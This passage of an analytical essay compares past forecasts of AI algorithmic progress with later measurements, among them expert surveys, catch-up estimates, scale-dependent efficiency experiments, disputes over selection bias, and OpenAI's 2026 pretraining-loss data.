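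The inputs also depend on one another. Funding pays for researchers and computers, researchers devise the algorithms, and cheaper computers let them test more ideas. A respondent who imagines slower hardware progress has to decide whether algorithms would also have improved more slowly, and the question gives no guidance. If the respondent assumes they would have, the same lost progress is counted under both inputs.

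Grace and colleagues argue that the fairly even answers in 2023 are evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the main driver of progress. The answers suggest that respondents didn't hold that view, but they are weaker evidence about what actually caused progress. If all five inputs were necessary, halving any one of them would slow progress a lot, regardless of how much of the progress was credited to each.

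The meaning of half as much algorithmic progress is also unclear when efficiency grows exponentially. If efficiency improved 3x a year for ten years, the total gain would be about 59,000x. Half of that progress would be 243x on a logarithmic scale but about 29,500x on a linear scale, which would put the field less than eight months behind. The remark about less frequent insights favors the logarithmic reading, but the survey specified the scale only in the hardware question.

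An answer also can't be converted into an annual factor. Two people who believed that efficiency had improved 1.2x and 3x a year could both answer 50% if they disagreed about how much efficiency matters. In the tournament's question 48, by contrast, forecasters predicted a factor by a given date.

The question on researcher effort comes closest to being useful to forecasters. If progress is proportional to effort raised to some power, and halving effort cuts progress by 25%, then the power is about 0.4 and doubling effort would speed progress up by a third. In 2022, Cotra proposed modeling a similar relationship, between research investment and algorithmic progress. But the respondents were judging AI capabilities as a whole, not just algorithms, and their opinions about how much a past cut would have mattered may be a poor guide to the effect of a future increase.

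Some respondents probably misunderstood the task. Grace and colleagues found many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, for every input. Taken literally, an answer of 100% for researcher effort means that halving the number of researchers would have eliminated all progress. Some respondents may have written down the progress that would remain instead of the progress lost. The organizers did test their questions by having people think aloud while taking the survey, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

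The worked examples in the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire may also have influenced the answers. The hardware question has examples of 75% and 20%, the researcher question has 50% and 20%, and the other three have only 20%, so the 75% example could have raised the hardware median. Nobody has tested this, but wording had large effects elsewhere in the survey. In 2023, respondents asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task gave a date 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years.

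### The answers beside the measured division of credit

The measured split between algorithms and hardware is in orders of magnitude. On that scale, halving an input's growth removes half of its contribution, so an answer of 50% for algorithms would mean that they had supplied all the progress, and no answer should be higher. The hardware answers are even harder to interpret this way. If hardware costs had fallen 5-fold instead of 20-fold, the fall would have been 46% smaller on a logarithmic scale, so the 2022 median answer of 60% would mean that cheaper hardware had supplied 130% of the progress.

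Measured in effective compute, the losses are much smaller than respondents estimated. Ho and colleagues' estimates for language models imply that effective compute grew by about 10.3 orders of magnitude from 2014 to 2023, 4.3 of them from algorithms. Halving the algorithmic part would have removed 21% of the total. If chips had cost four times as much, the same money would have bought a quarter of the compute, a loss of 0.6 orders of magnitude, or about 6%. Halving the funding would have removed 0.3, or about 3%, whereas the median respondents said 35% to 40%. Either respondents were including indirect effects, such as research that nobody would have done with less money, or they weren't thinking in orders of magnitude.

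All of the answers are too high by this standard, so it is fairer to compare the relative weight of algorithms and hardware. In the measured rows below, the ratio is the number of orders of magnitude from algorithms divided by the number from hardware. The first row uses the range in Grace's 2013 survey, as summarized by AI Impacts, and treats it as a ratio of orders of magnitude. The third row assumes that prices fell 20-fold per decade, as in the survey question. For respondents, the ratio is the median answer for algorithms divided by the median answer for computing costs.

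| Comparison | Period | Algorithms relative to hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grace's six domains | Up to about 2013 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Image classifiers, against computing prices | 2012–2019 | 1.6 |
| Language models, against computing prices | 2014–2023 | 3.7 |
| Language models, against all training compute | 2014–2023 | 0.7 |
| Respondents in 2016 | About 2006–2016 | 1.0 |
| Respondents in 2022 | About 2012–2022 | 0.8 |

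Whether the respondents were right depends mostly on what "hardware" means. The survey question was about the price of computing, and if hardware progress is measured by price, respondents in 2022 gave algorithms too little weight. Ho and colleagues instead count all growth in training compute, most of which came from larger budgets, and by that measure the 2022 respondents were about right. The first comparison is closer to the question's wording, but some respondents may have been thinking of growth in compute generally, which was much more visible than the fall in prices.

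The 2016 respondents were judging an earlier decade, for which Grace's range is the nearest measurement, and their answers fell at the top of that range. The 2023 survey best matches the period of the language data, and its respondents ranked computing costs first and algorithms near the bottom. This ranking is the strongest sign that respondents underrated algorithms, but it is still weak evidence. Companies might have spent less on training if chips had been more expensive, so cheaper computing may explain some of the growth in budgets.

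The measurements are too uncertain to establish whether respondents gave algorithms too little weight or too much. If algorithmic progress was nine times slower than Ho and colleagues estimated, as Whitfill argues it could have been, its ratio to progress in hardware prices falls from 3.7 to about 0.4, which would mean respondents gave algorithms too much weight. Ho and colleagues also attributed as little as 5% of the improvement between some pairs of models to algorithms.

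The drop in ranking by 2023 fits one of their findings, that algorithms accounted for a smaller share of the improvement between later models as developers scaled up training. But the survey took place in October 2023, after a year when ChatGPT and GPT-4 drew attention to very large models, so respondents may simply have been reacting to the news.

Respondents' knowledge of the subject also varied, since they came from all areas of AI, including many where nobody has measured training efficiency. Grace and colleagues found that researchers in industry responded at only 61% of the base rate, and those with at least 1,000 citations at 69%. Companies train the largest models and don't publish all of their methods, so the survey probably underrepresents the people best placed to know how much efficiency had improved.

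### Other expert surveys

The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) lists eight other surveys of AI experts from 2009 to 2019. It is unclear whether any of them asked for a direct split between software and hardware. One of the eight, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022), surveyed the 2016 respondents again in 2019, but its main results concern the timing and effects of advanced AI. AI Impacts warns that many of that survey's questions were reworded, so much of its data is hard to compare with the 2016 and 2022 rounds. AI Impacts ran its own survey again in 2024, and its FAQ lists those results as "coming soon".

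*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports a survey of experts on how much faster AI research would advance with unlimited computing resources. Of those surveyed, 51.2% thought the rate of progress would at least double. Nearly half therefore expected less than a doubling, which suggests that they saw ideas, data or people as the tighter limit. Like the answers to Grace's questions, these responses don't divide credit for progress between algorithms and hardware, and they concern the future rather than the past decade.

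The same experts also gave a probability above 75% that training compute would keep growing for another ten years at the rate OpenAI had reported in 2018, when it found a 300,000-fold increase since 2012. That rate is at least 8x a year, while Ho and colleagues put the growth at about 4x. The experts seem to have expected too much growth in compute, as did the Metaculus forecasters who overestimated the largest training runs of 2022 and 2023.

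## The dispute of 2025 and 2026 over how fast progress had been

Until the second half of 2025, earlier forecasts were usually judged against Ho and colleagues' halving time of about eight months, or nearly 3x a year. Within about six months, researchers had challenged that rate as either too slow or too fast. One analysis estimated recent catch-up progress at 16x to 60x a year, while a criticism of the 2024 statistics implied that the true rate might be as low as 1.1x. A forecast of 1.3x a year, close to Cotra's average, is far too slow compared with the 16x to 60x estimate but too fast if the true rate is 1.1x.

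### Catch-up progress of 16x to 60x a year

The highest estimate comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which Scher published in December 2025. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten common benchmarks.

Scher picked a score, such as 20, and listed the models that had reached it in order of release. He kept only those that did so with less training compute than any model before them, and drew a straight line through them with compute on a logarithmic scale. The slope of that line is the number of orders of magnitude by which the compute for that score fell each year. At a score of 20 the slope is 0.93, and 10^0.93 is 8.6, so the requirement fell 8.6x a year. Scher repeated this at intervals of five points. Some of the results were:

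| Score to reach | Fall in compute per year | Models on the line | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 8.6x | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 |
| 25 | 210x | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 |
| 30 | 17x | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 |
| 45 | 30,000x | 6 | February to September 2025 |
| 50 | 2.1x | 2 | August to September 2025 |

The median slope is 16x a year. Scher's own weighted average, which favors the levels with more data, is 57x, rounded to 60x in the title.

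The 30,000x figure shows how unreliable a single slope can be. The line covers only seven months, over which it falls about 300-fold. It starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with about a tenth of the estimated compute, and Scher agrees that nobody made training ten times more efficient in that week. A commenter suspected that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama model, both widely regarded as inefficient, were producing the whole result. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44x, the median stayed at 16x, and the commenter withdrew the objection.

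Errors in the compute estimates are a bigger problem because they don't cancel out. The method always selects the model with the least compute, so an estimate that is too low can set the trend, while one that is too high usually has no effect. Wrong figures for a couple of models had pushed an early version of the result to about 200x. The median is 13x with only the most reliable compute estimates and 70x with every available estimate.

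Even with perfect compute figures, benchmark scores would exaggerate the rate of progress. Test questions leak into training text over time, and developers tune newer models to popular benchmarks. The index also includes tasks in which a model operates software tools, which hardly anyone trained for in 2023, so it makes older models look worse than they did at the time.

Reasoning training also complicates the estimates because it can move compute from training to use. Scher checked the trend against two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B came out, the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, an efficiency gain of roughly 40x a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers and writes so many more tokens that it costs more to use. Scher thinks this matters little for judging dangerous capabilities,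 since using a model is cheap compared with the budgets of many bad actors. It matters more for scoring forecasts of training compute.

Closed models are largely missing, because their developers rarely disclose enough to estimate training compute. OpenAI's o1 would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and plausibly used less compute, so including it would have made that slope less steep. In general, omitting closed models could make the estimate too high or too low, and the commenter expected it would usually be too low.

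Small models also learn from the output of large ones, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. Distillation saves compute for a developer who is catching up, but it doesn't help anyone train the first model at a new level, which is what the 2020 timeline forecasts were about. Even so, the commenter who raised most of these objections thought 3x a year was too low for catch-up progress.

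### An estimate from falling prices

The price of using a model is public even when its training compute is not. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used archived price lists from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of running each model through a benchmark. They multiplied the tokens the model used by the lowest price any provider charged. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering tasks).

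They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and β₂ is the rate at which the price of a given score changes. The main sample excludes any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one. In that sample, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on the science questions and 11.7 a year on the mathematics questions.

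Prices can fall because companies accept lower profits, so Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation for open-weight models. Anyone can download and host these, and competition should keep their price near the cost of running them. Their prices fell 4.6x and 4.7x a year. Dividing by 1.43, to remove a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs, leaves 3.2x and 3.3x, which the paper attributes to algorithmic progress. (The hardware source they cite is titled as a 30% yearly gain in performance per dollar. If that is the right reading, the divisor should be 1.3 and the results about 3.5x and 3.6x.)

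The 90% intervals run from about 1.5x to 7x and from 1.4x to 8x, and the result depends heavily on which models are counted. Including every open model lowers the adjusted figures to 1.9x on the mathematics and 0.85x on the science questions, which would mean that efficiency on the science questions got worse. Gundlach and colleagues reply that many developers optimize for other goals, such as speed, so the cheapest models are a better guide to what is technically possible. That is reasonable, but restricting the sample this way also favors finding that prices fell, because a later model stays in only if it is cheaper or better than its predecessors.

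The larger difficulty for scoring forecasts is that these savings are in running a model, while Cotra and the other early forecasters were predicting training compute. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, which may not reduce training compute at all. A forecast could therefore be right about training compute and still look wrong when compared with the fall in prices.

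### Retraining old designs

The same research group, MIT FutureTech, also tested training efficiency directly. Its experiments are the basis for the finding, mentioned earlier, that 91% of the gains came from innovations that depend on scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' rate implies for 2012 to 2023.

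They began with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, put back one older component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. A newer activation function, the simple operation applied inside each layer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and rearranging the step that keeps the numbers inside the network at a stable size by 1.87. Newer learning-rate schedules saved less than 5%.

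Multiplying the savings from four such changes gives an expected combined saving of about 3.4x, but when the researchers reversed all four at once, the difference was only 1.33x. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T. The components of each design suit one another, so multiplying the gains reported for separate inventions overstates their combined effect. The 1.33x figure is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives 2.7x.

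Small refinements therefore accounted for far less than 22,000x. The researchers next tested whether savings grow with size. They trained Transformers of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and a similar range of LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modeling before the Transformer. An LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach the better loss of 4.4.

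### A saving that grows with the training run

The fitted curves in a later version of the paper show how one invention can save little at small scale and a great deal at large scale. C is training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the loss that the researchers assume no model can go below:

Transformer loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

With 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer's loss is 1.9 + 3.47, or about 5.4. For the LSTM to match it, 39.7 × C^(−0.067) must also equal 3.47, which requires about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The same calculation for larger models gives:

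| Transformer's training compute | Loss reached | LSTM compute for the same loss | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 5.4 | 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6x |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 4.2 | 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 37x |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 3.1 | 5 × 10²² FLOP | 540x |
| 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 | 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,000x |

The Transformer is the same in every row. The saving grows about sixfold with every hundredfold increase in compute because the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows.

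Anyone who measures modern models against the LSTM will therefore find algorithmic progress in every year that developers scale up. In an illustration by Gundlach and colleagues, a series of growing models that all use the same methods appears to progress by about 63% a year. These models are mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only part of the network for each token and need about half the compute of an ordinary Transformer. That saving stays the same as the models grow, so measuring them against an ordinary Transformer shows no progress.

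The other innovation that depends on scale is the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated, rather than tested, how much compute a developer would waste by following the older rule. Their formula gives a saving of about 1.2x at 10²⁰ FLOP and nearly 10x at 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The larger figure is much higher than the 1.25x to 1.6x in the published version of Ho and colleagues' study.

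In the paper's first version, these sources together explained a 6,930x gain from 2012 to 2023, or 2.2x a year. The later version lowers the total to 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The paper suggests that better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens and many small innovations could account for the rest of the 22,000x.

The totals are extrapolated from LSTM runs that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to training runs a million times larger. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be 485x or about 36,000x, which is 1.75x or 2.6x a year. The comparison may also understate how well LSTMs scale, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might narrow the gap.

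An earlier project reached a similar conclusion with different evidence. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three refinements that work at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5x. From published work, the team estimated that the Transformer saves 10x to 50x at large scale. One of the three refinements, FlashAttention, makes chips finish the same operations sooner, so part of the 3.5x may be speed rather than saved computation. The team tested only one model size, so its evidence that gains depend on scale comes mostly from the literature.

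Dependence on scale makes past rates of progress harder to extrapolate. If training runs stop growing, the part of measured progress that came from scaling up should stop too, even if researchers keep having good ideas at the same pace. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats this as weak evidence that forecasts based on past rates are invalid.

### Byrnes's case against the usual figures

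In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that three similar figures agree by accident, because they describe different things. The figures are Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time, a guess of about 4x a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (a halving time of 6 months), and the 3x a year from falling prices (7.5 months).

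On the first point, Byrnes follows the MIT experiments. If developers adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only made it larger, a comparison with the LSTM would still show continuing algorithmic progress. One reader doubted that Ho and colleagues had made this mistake, because their data include many models of different sizes from after 2018. If later models were no better at the same compute, the fit should show no progress. This is right in principle, but the reader also acknowledged that time and compute rose together in those data, the problem described earlier.

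Amodei's guess of 4x a year seemed incredible to Byrnes because it compounds to about 16,000x over seven years. Byrnes suspects some gains are counted twice. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that it can use only 40% of their capacity, down from 60%. If its engineers bring the share back up to 60%, someone could call that a 1.5x algorithmic gain, but the only net change is the extra chips, which an outsider has already counted as more compute. Several readers pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate, not a seven-year average. Byrnes softened his wording but still thought Amodei's remarks implied at least 3,000x.

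Byrnes accepts the price-based figure as a measure of how cheaply people can run a model of a given capability. He thinks distillation is the main cause of the gains. As the best models improve, small models trained on their output improve too, and reach standards that once required a large model.

Byrnes estimates that the core learning method has become less than 10x more efficient since 2018, a gain of about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Byrnes multiplied rough guesses of up to 3x for mixture-of-experts designs, 1.5x for the refinements in the MIT experiments and 2x for everything those experiments left out. The first version of the essay said 3x to 5x, but Byrnes raised the figure after a reader listed 15 techniques from recent Chinese models that the MIT group had not tested. A member of that group replied that its study stopped in mid-2023, before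 most of those techniques came into use. Byrnes, who reports having no experience of training language models, acknowledged that the estimate has little support.

It also leaves out data, which could be the larger part of the progress. Of nanochat's roughly 40x gain over GPT-2, Byrnes tentatively credits 8x to better data and 5x to better learning methods. A few months earlier, Beren (2025) had argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most gains come from data, while noting signs that new designs and optimizers were starting to contribute more than they had between 2022 and 2024. Patel and Han's 2026 experiments, described at the start, also support the case for data.

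### Whitfill's correction and Ho's reply

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) had raised a more technical objection in August 2025. Developers choose how much data to use partly according to how good their methods are. A company with excellent methods might release a leading model without much data, while a weaker rival uses far more to keep up. An analyst who can't see the quality of the methods would conclude that extra data does little good.

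This matters because Ho and colleagues calculate their rate by dividing the yearly improvement by the exponent on data, so an exponent that is too small makes the rate too high. Their exponent is about 0.04, whereas controlled experiments with fixed methods give about 0.37. Whitfill concluded, as a first pass, that progress might be overstated by a factor of nine. Dividing the growth rate by nine would turn an 8.4-month halving time into about six years, or progress of 1.1x a year.

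The bias can also make progress look slower than it was. If the companies with the most data also have the best methods, the estimate attributes gains from better methods to data. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year could appear as 93% or as 16.5%, depending on which pattern held.

The factor of nine is probably too large for another reason. The exponent of 0.37 describes how quickly more data reduces the loss above a fixed floor. Ho and colleagues' preferred equation has no floor, so its exponent describes the whole loss, which falls more slowly in percentage terms. Their yearly improvement is also a percentage of the whole loss, so it is smaller for the same reason. Replacing only the exponent in the ratio therefore exaggerates the correction. Whitfill acknowledges that the exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection.

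Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, answered these criticisms in early 2026 in Epoch AI's newsletter. He conceded that Whitfill's point might be devastating and that almost all existing estimates, including his own, had been misleading about where progress comes from. Many of the gains that researchers had attributed to a steady stream of new algorithms might instead come from better data or from scaling up a few old inventions. He also granted that tuning models to benchmarks inflates the estimates somewhat.

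Ho still disputed that progress had been slow. He cited gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's 2025 open model, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. From this comparison, he estimated efficiency gains of 2x to 5x a year. Among the other 2025 estimates he listed, one based on an index of many benchmarks gave 6x a year by its main method and 20x by a simpler one, and another gave 3x. Ho doubts that so many approaches would give high figures by coincidence, but most of them rely on the same kind of public compute estimates and benchmark scores, so they could share errors.

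Ho also had doubts about the MIT experiments. They extrapolate a long way from very small models and don't test the effects of data or post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a model that follows instructions and reasons. Capabilities had also improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most progress comes from scaling up.

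Ho's best guess for efficiency gains across all training, including post-training, was 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. He was uneasy about this number because it implies that DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times more efficient, though the two designs don't look that different. He thinks better data and the gains' dependence on scale help explain the gap, but he isn't sure they are enough.

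### One forecast under every measure

The table compares a forecast of 1.3x a year with each estimate, using the share of growth defined at the start. A share below 100% means the forecast was too low.

| Measure | Period | Measured annual factor | Share of growth expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catch-up on benchmarks, weighted average | 2023–2025 | 57x | 6% |
| Catch-up on benchmarks, median | 2023–2025 | 16x | 9% |
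| Ho's best guess, including post-training | Mid-2020s | 10x | 11% |
| Prices of the most efficient open models, science questions | 2024–2025 | 3.2x | 22% |
| Ho and colleagues' fit, 8.4 months | 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 26% |
| MIT experiments, large models against the LSTM | 2012–2023 | 2.1x | 36% |
| MIT experiments, gains after the first Transformers | 2020–2025 | 1.9x | 41% |
| Patel and Han, model recipes and data together | 2019–2025 | 1.9x | 41% |
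| Image classifiers matching AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7x | 50% |
| nanochat against GPT-2, without hardware and engineering | 2019–2026 | 1.7x | 50% |
| Byrnes's estimate for core learning methods | 2018–2026 | At most 1.3x | 90% or more |
| Patel and Han, model recipes alone | 2019–2025 | 1.2x | 120% |
| MIT experiments, very small models | 2012–2023 | 1.2x | 140% |
| Ho and colleagues' fit with Whitfill's ninefold correction | 2012–2023 | 1.1x | 240% |

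Cotra's forecast is close to three of these measures: Byrnes's estimate, Patel and Han's figure for recipes alone, and the MIT result for very small models. It is clearly too fast only under Whitfill's correction, which is probably too large. But Cotra was forecasting how far the compute needed for an enormous training run would fall, counting any steady improvement in methods or data. The three measures close to the forecast leave out data, gains that appear only at scale, or both.

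The measures that run from 2012 have a different fault, which is that they include the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. Cotra estimated the compute needed with 2020 methods, which already included the Transformer, so that advantage shouldn't count as a gain that Cotra failed to predict. The two rows at 1.9x a year exclude it. For the MIT row, the first version of the paper reports a total gain of 21,400x for the largest models of 2025. Dividing by the 846x that came from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers leaves about 25x from other refinements. Some of these predate 2020, so spreading all 25x over five years slightly overstates the rate. The other row multiplies Patel and Han's 12.0x for data by their 3.7x for recipes.

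The two estimates agree partly by luck, since the MIT figure excludes most gains from data and Patel and Han's models were small. Still, they are the fairest tests here of a 2020 forecast about pretraining. By both, a forecaster who said 1.3x expected about 40% of the growth, and Cotra's average of 1.35x comes to 46% or 47%. The superforecasters' 1.5x would come to about two thirds, though they were forecasting image classification. Neither row includes post-training, and counting it would lower all of these shares.

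## Forecasts made from 2023 to 2025 and the acceleration of 2026

The 2022 vision study and the 2024 language study gave forecasters faster rates to start from, and their figures rose from Cotra's average of 1.35x a year to between about 2x and 4x. Some of the new figures are predictions about later years. Others are estimates of the rate at the time of writing, which can be checked against later measurements of that rate but not against later progress.

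### Epoch AI's default rates

Epoch AI published its Direct Approach model in May 2023 and said Cotra's was the most similar earlier forecast. The model's first default rate of algorithmic progress came from a poll of Epoch AI researchers. Epoch AI replaced it in July with a rate based on the vision study and revised it again in October.

| In use from | Basis | 80% interval, OOM per year | Annual factor |
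| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | Internal poll | 0.35 to 0.75 | 2.2x to 5.6x |
| July 31, 2023 | Vision study | 0.21 to 0.65 | 1.6x to 4.5x |
| October 20, 2023 | Vision study, revised | 0.24 to 0.78 | 1.8x to 6.0x |

Even the slow end of each range is faster than Cotra's average. But the model multiplies the vision rate by a "domain transfer multiplier" to account for how much faster or slower progress might be for a potentially transformative model than for an image classifier. Cotra made the same adjustment by judgment in 2020, while Epoch AI polled its staff and entered a whole distribution.

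The distribution's median is about 0.66, with an 80% interval from 0.36 to 1.24. Epoch AI's researchers therefore expected progress toward transformative models to be about two thirds as fast as in vision, and gave roughly a one in five chance that it would be faster. With the central vision rate of 0.4 OOM, the result is:

0.4 × 0.66 ≈ 0.27 OOM per year, or 1.8x

That is a halving time of nearly 14 months. The technical appendix gives a different baseline, 0.55 OOM, which is the midpoint of the original poll and may be left over from the first version. That baseline would make the median rate 2.3x. Both rates are below the 2.5x that people usually associate with the model, the second only slightly.

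Epoch AI also capped the total gain, as Cotra had, but much more loosely. The median cap is about 5.2 orders of magnitude beyond the methods of the early 2020s, or 160,000x, while Cotra's caps ran from 100x to 100,000x. The formula slows progress gradually as the total approaches the cap:

total gain = cap × (1 − e^(−uncapped gain / cap))

The formula reduces the uncapped gain by only about half a percent when that gain is 1% of the cap, and by 37% when it equals the cap. At 1.8x a year, the uncapped gain would take about 20 years to reach the typical cap, so the cap has almost no effect on the gains assumed in the model for the 2020s.

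Epoch AI warned readers not to treat the model's output as its authors' overall view. The model was meant to show what would happen if current trends continued, so the default rate is a conditional forecast. However, the poll answers behind the multiplier reflect what the staff believed.

### Aschenbrenner, Amodei and *AI 2027*

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner put the long-run trend in algorithmic efficiency at about 0.5 orders of magnitude, or 3.2x, a year and expected it to continue. He predicted that by the end of 2027, algorithms would be about 100 times as efficient as GPT-4's, with a range from 10 to 1,000 times. Over four years, that range equals 1.8x to 5.6x a year, almost the same as Epoch AI's revised interval. The prediction mostly concerns pretraining, because Aschenbrenner counted gains from step-by-step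 reasoning, tool use and similar techniques separately, as "unhobbling".

In a January 2025 essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek, Dario Amodei guessed that the current rate of progress was about 4x a year. He started from the 1.68x a year in Hernandez and Brown's paper and said that progress had probably sped up a lot since. He noted that the older figure left out engineering efficiency and hardware. It is unclear whether the 4x includes them, and if it does, the figure for algorithms alone would be lower. Amodei used the rate to argue that DeepSeek's cheap new model was roughly on trend. This tested the rate against an existing model, and he gave no year in which to check it again.

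The AI Futures Project, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, AI assistants make the leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 than it would be without them. If progress would otherwise run at 3x a year, a 50% speedup on the logarithmic scale would raise it to 3^1.5, or about 5.2x. But the claim concerns only the ratio between the two rates, and nobody can observe how fast the same company would have progressed without its assistants. A measured rate of 5x in 2026 could mean that the claim was right, or that the underlying rate was already higher than 3x.

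### OpenAI's loss measurements

The newest evidence on pretraining comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI's chief scientist released in November 2026. It reports internal measurements of how well the company's base models predict text. Pachocki wanted AI companies to compare models by this measure and base shared safety standards on it. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had held out of training.

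The measure is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, it is the average of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token that actually came next in the test text. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%, the three values would be 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, and the loss would be their average, 0.80.

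OpenAI's models are in that region. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026). Below a loss of 0.8, models became far more capable in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics, and at around 0.76 they began to solve long-standing open problems one after another.

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left out OpenAI's newest internal model, which is not yet public. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till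 glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

The loss fell unevenly before 2026. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered it by about 0.08, slightly more than the total drop in METR's first line from late 2022 to February 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. The earlier slope of 0.022 therefore averages one large step and a long plateau, and the "seven times" figure compares 2026 mostly with the plateau.

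Part of the plateau could come from a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that splits the same file into fewer, longer tokens leaves more to predict in each one. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens and the loss is 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If a new tokenizer needs only 950 tokens and the model is equally good, the loss per token rises to 0.96, which would cancel more than two years of decline at the earlier rate. An uncorrected change would therefore make progress before 2026 look slower than it was, but it could not explain why the loss fell so fast afterward if the newer models all use the same tokenizer.

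The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the whole curve might be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. The sample is also all code, so a company that added more code to its training text would lower its loss on this test by more than its models improved at predicting text in general. Raschka expects some future gains to come from choosing how much code to include in the training text.

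### What it would take to turn loss into efficiency

A fall in loss is not a measurement of algorithmic progress, because a company can lower the loss by using more compute with unchanged methods. The scaling laws described earlier give the relation. For a well-balanced training run with fixed methods,

loss = E + k / C^γ

where C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, k depends on the methods, and γ is the exponent that says how quickly compute helps. In the Chinchilla scaling law, which the Direct Approach model also uses, the exponents for parameters and data are 0.34 and 0.28. Together they give γ = (0.34 × 0.28) / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.154.

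To go from a loss of L₁ to a loss of L₂ with the old methods, a developer would have to multiply compute by

((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/γ)

The main unknown is E, which measures how much of OpenAI's code is impossible to predict even in principle. The table's figures for the growth in effective compute between GPT-4's loss of 0.91 and a loss of 0.76 also rely on the Chinchilla exponent, which comes from ordinary text and may not suit code.

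| Assumed loss that cannot be removed | Growth in effective compute from 0.91 to 0.76 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 3x |
| 0.4 | 10x |
| 0.6 | 74x |
| 0.7 | 3,500x |

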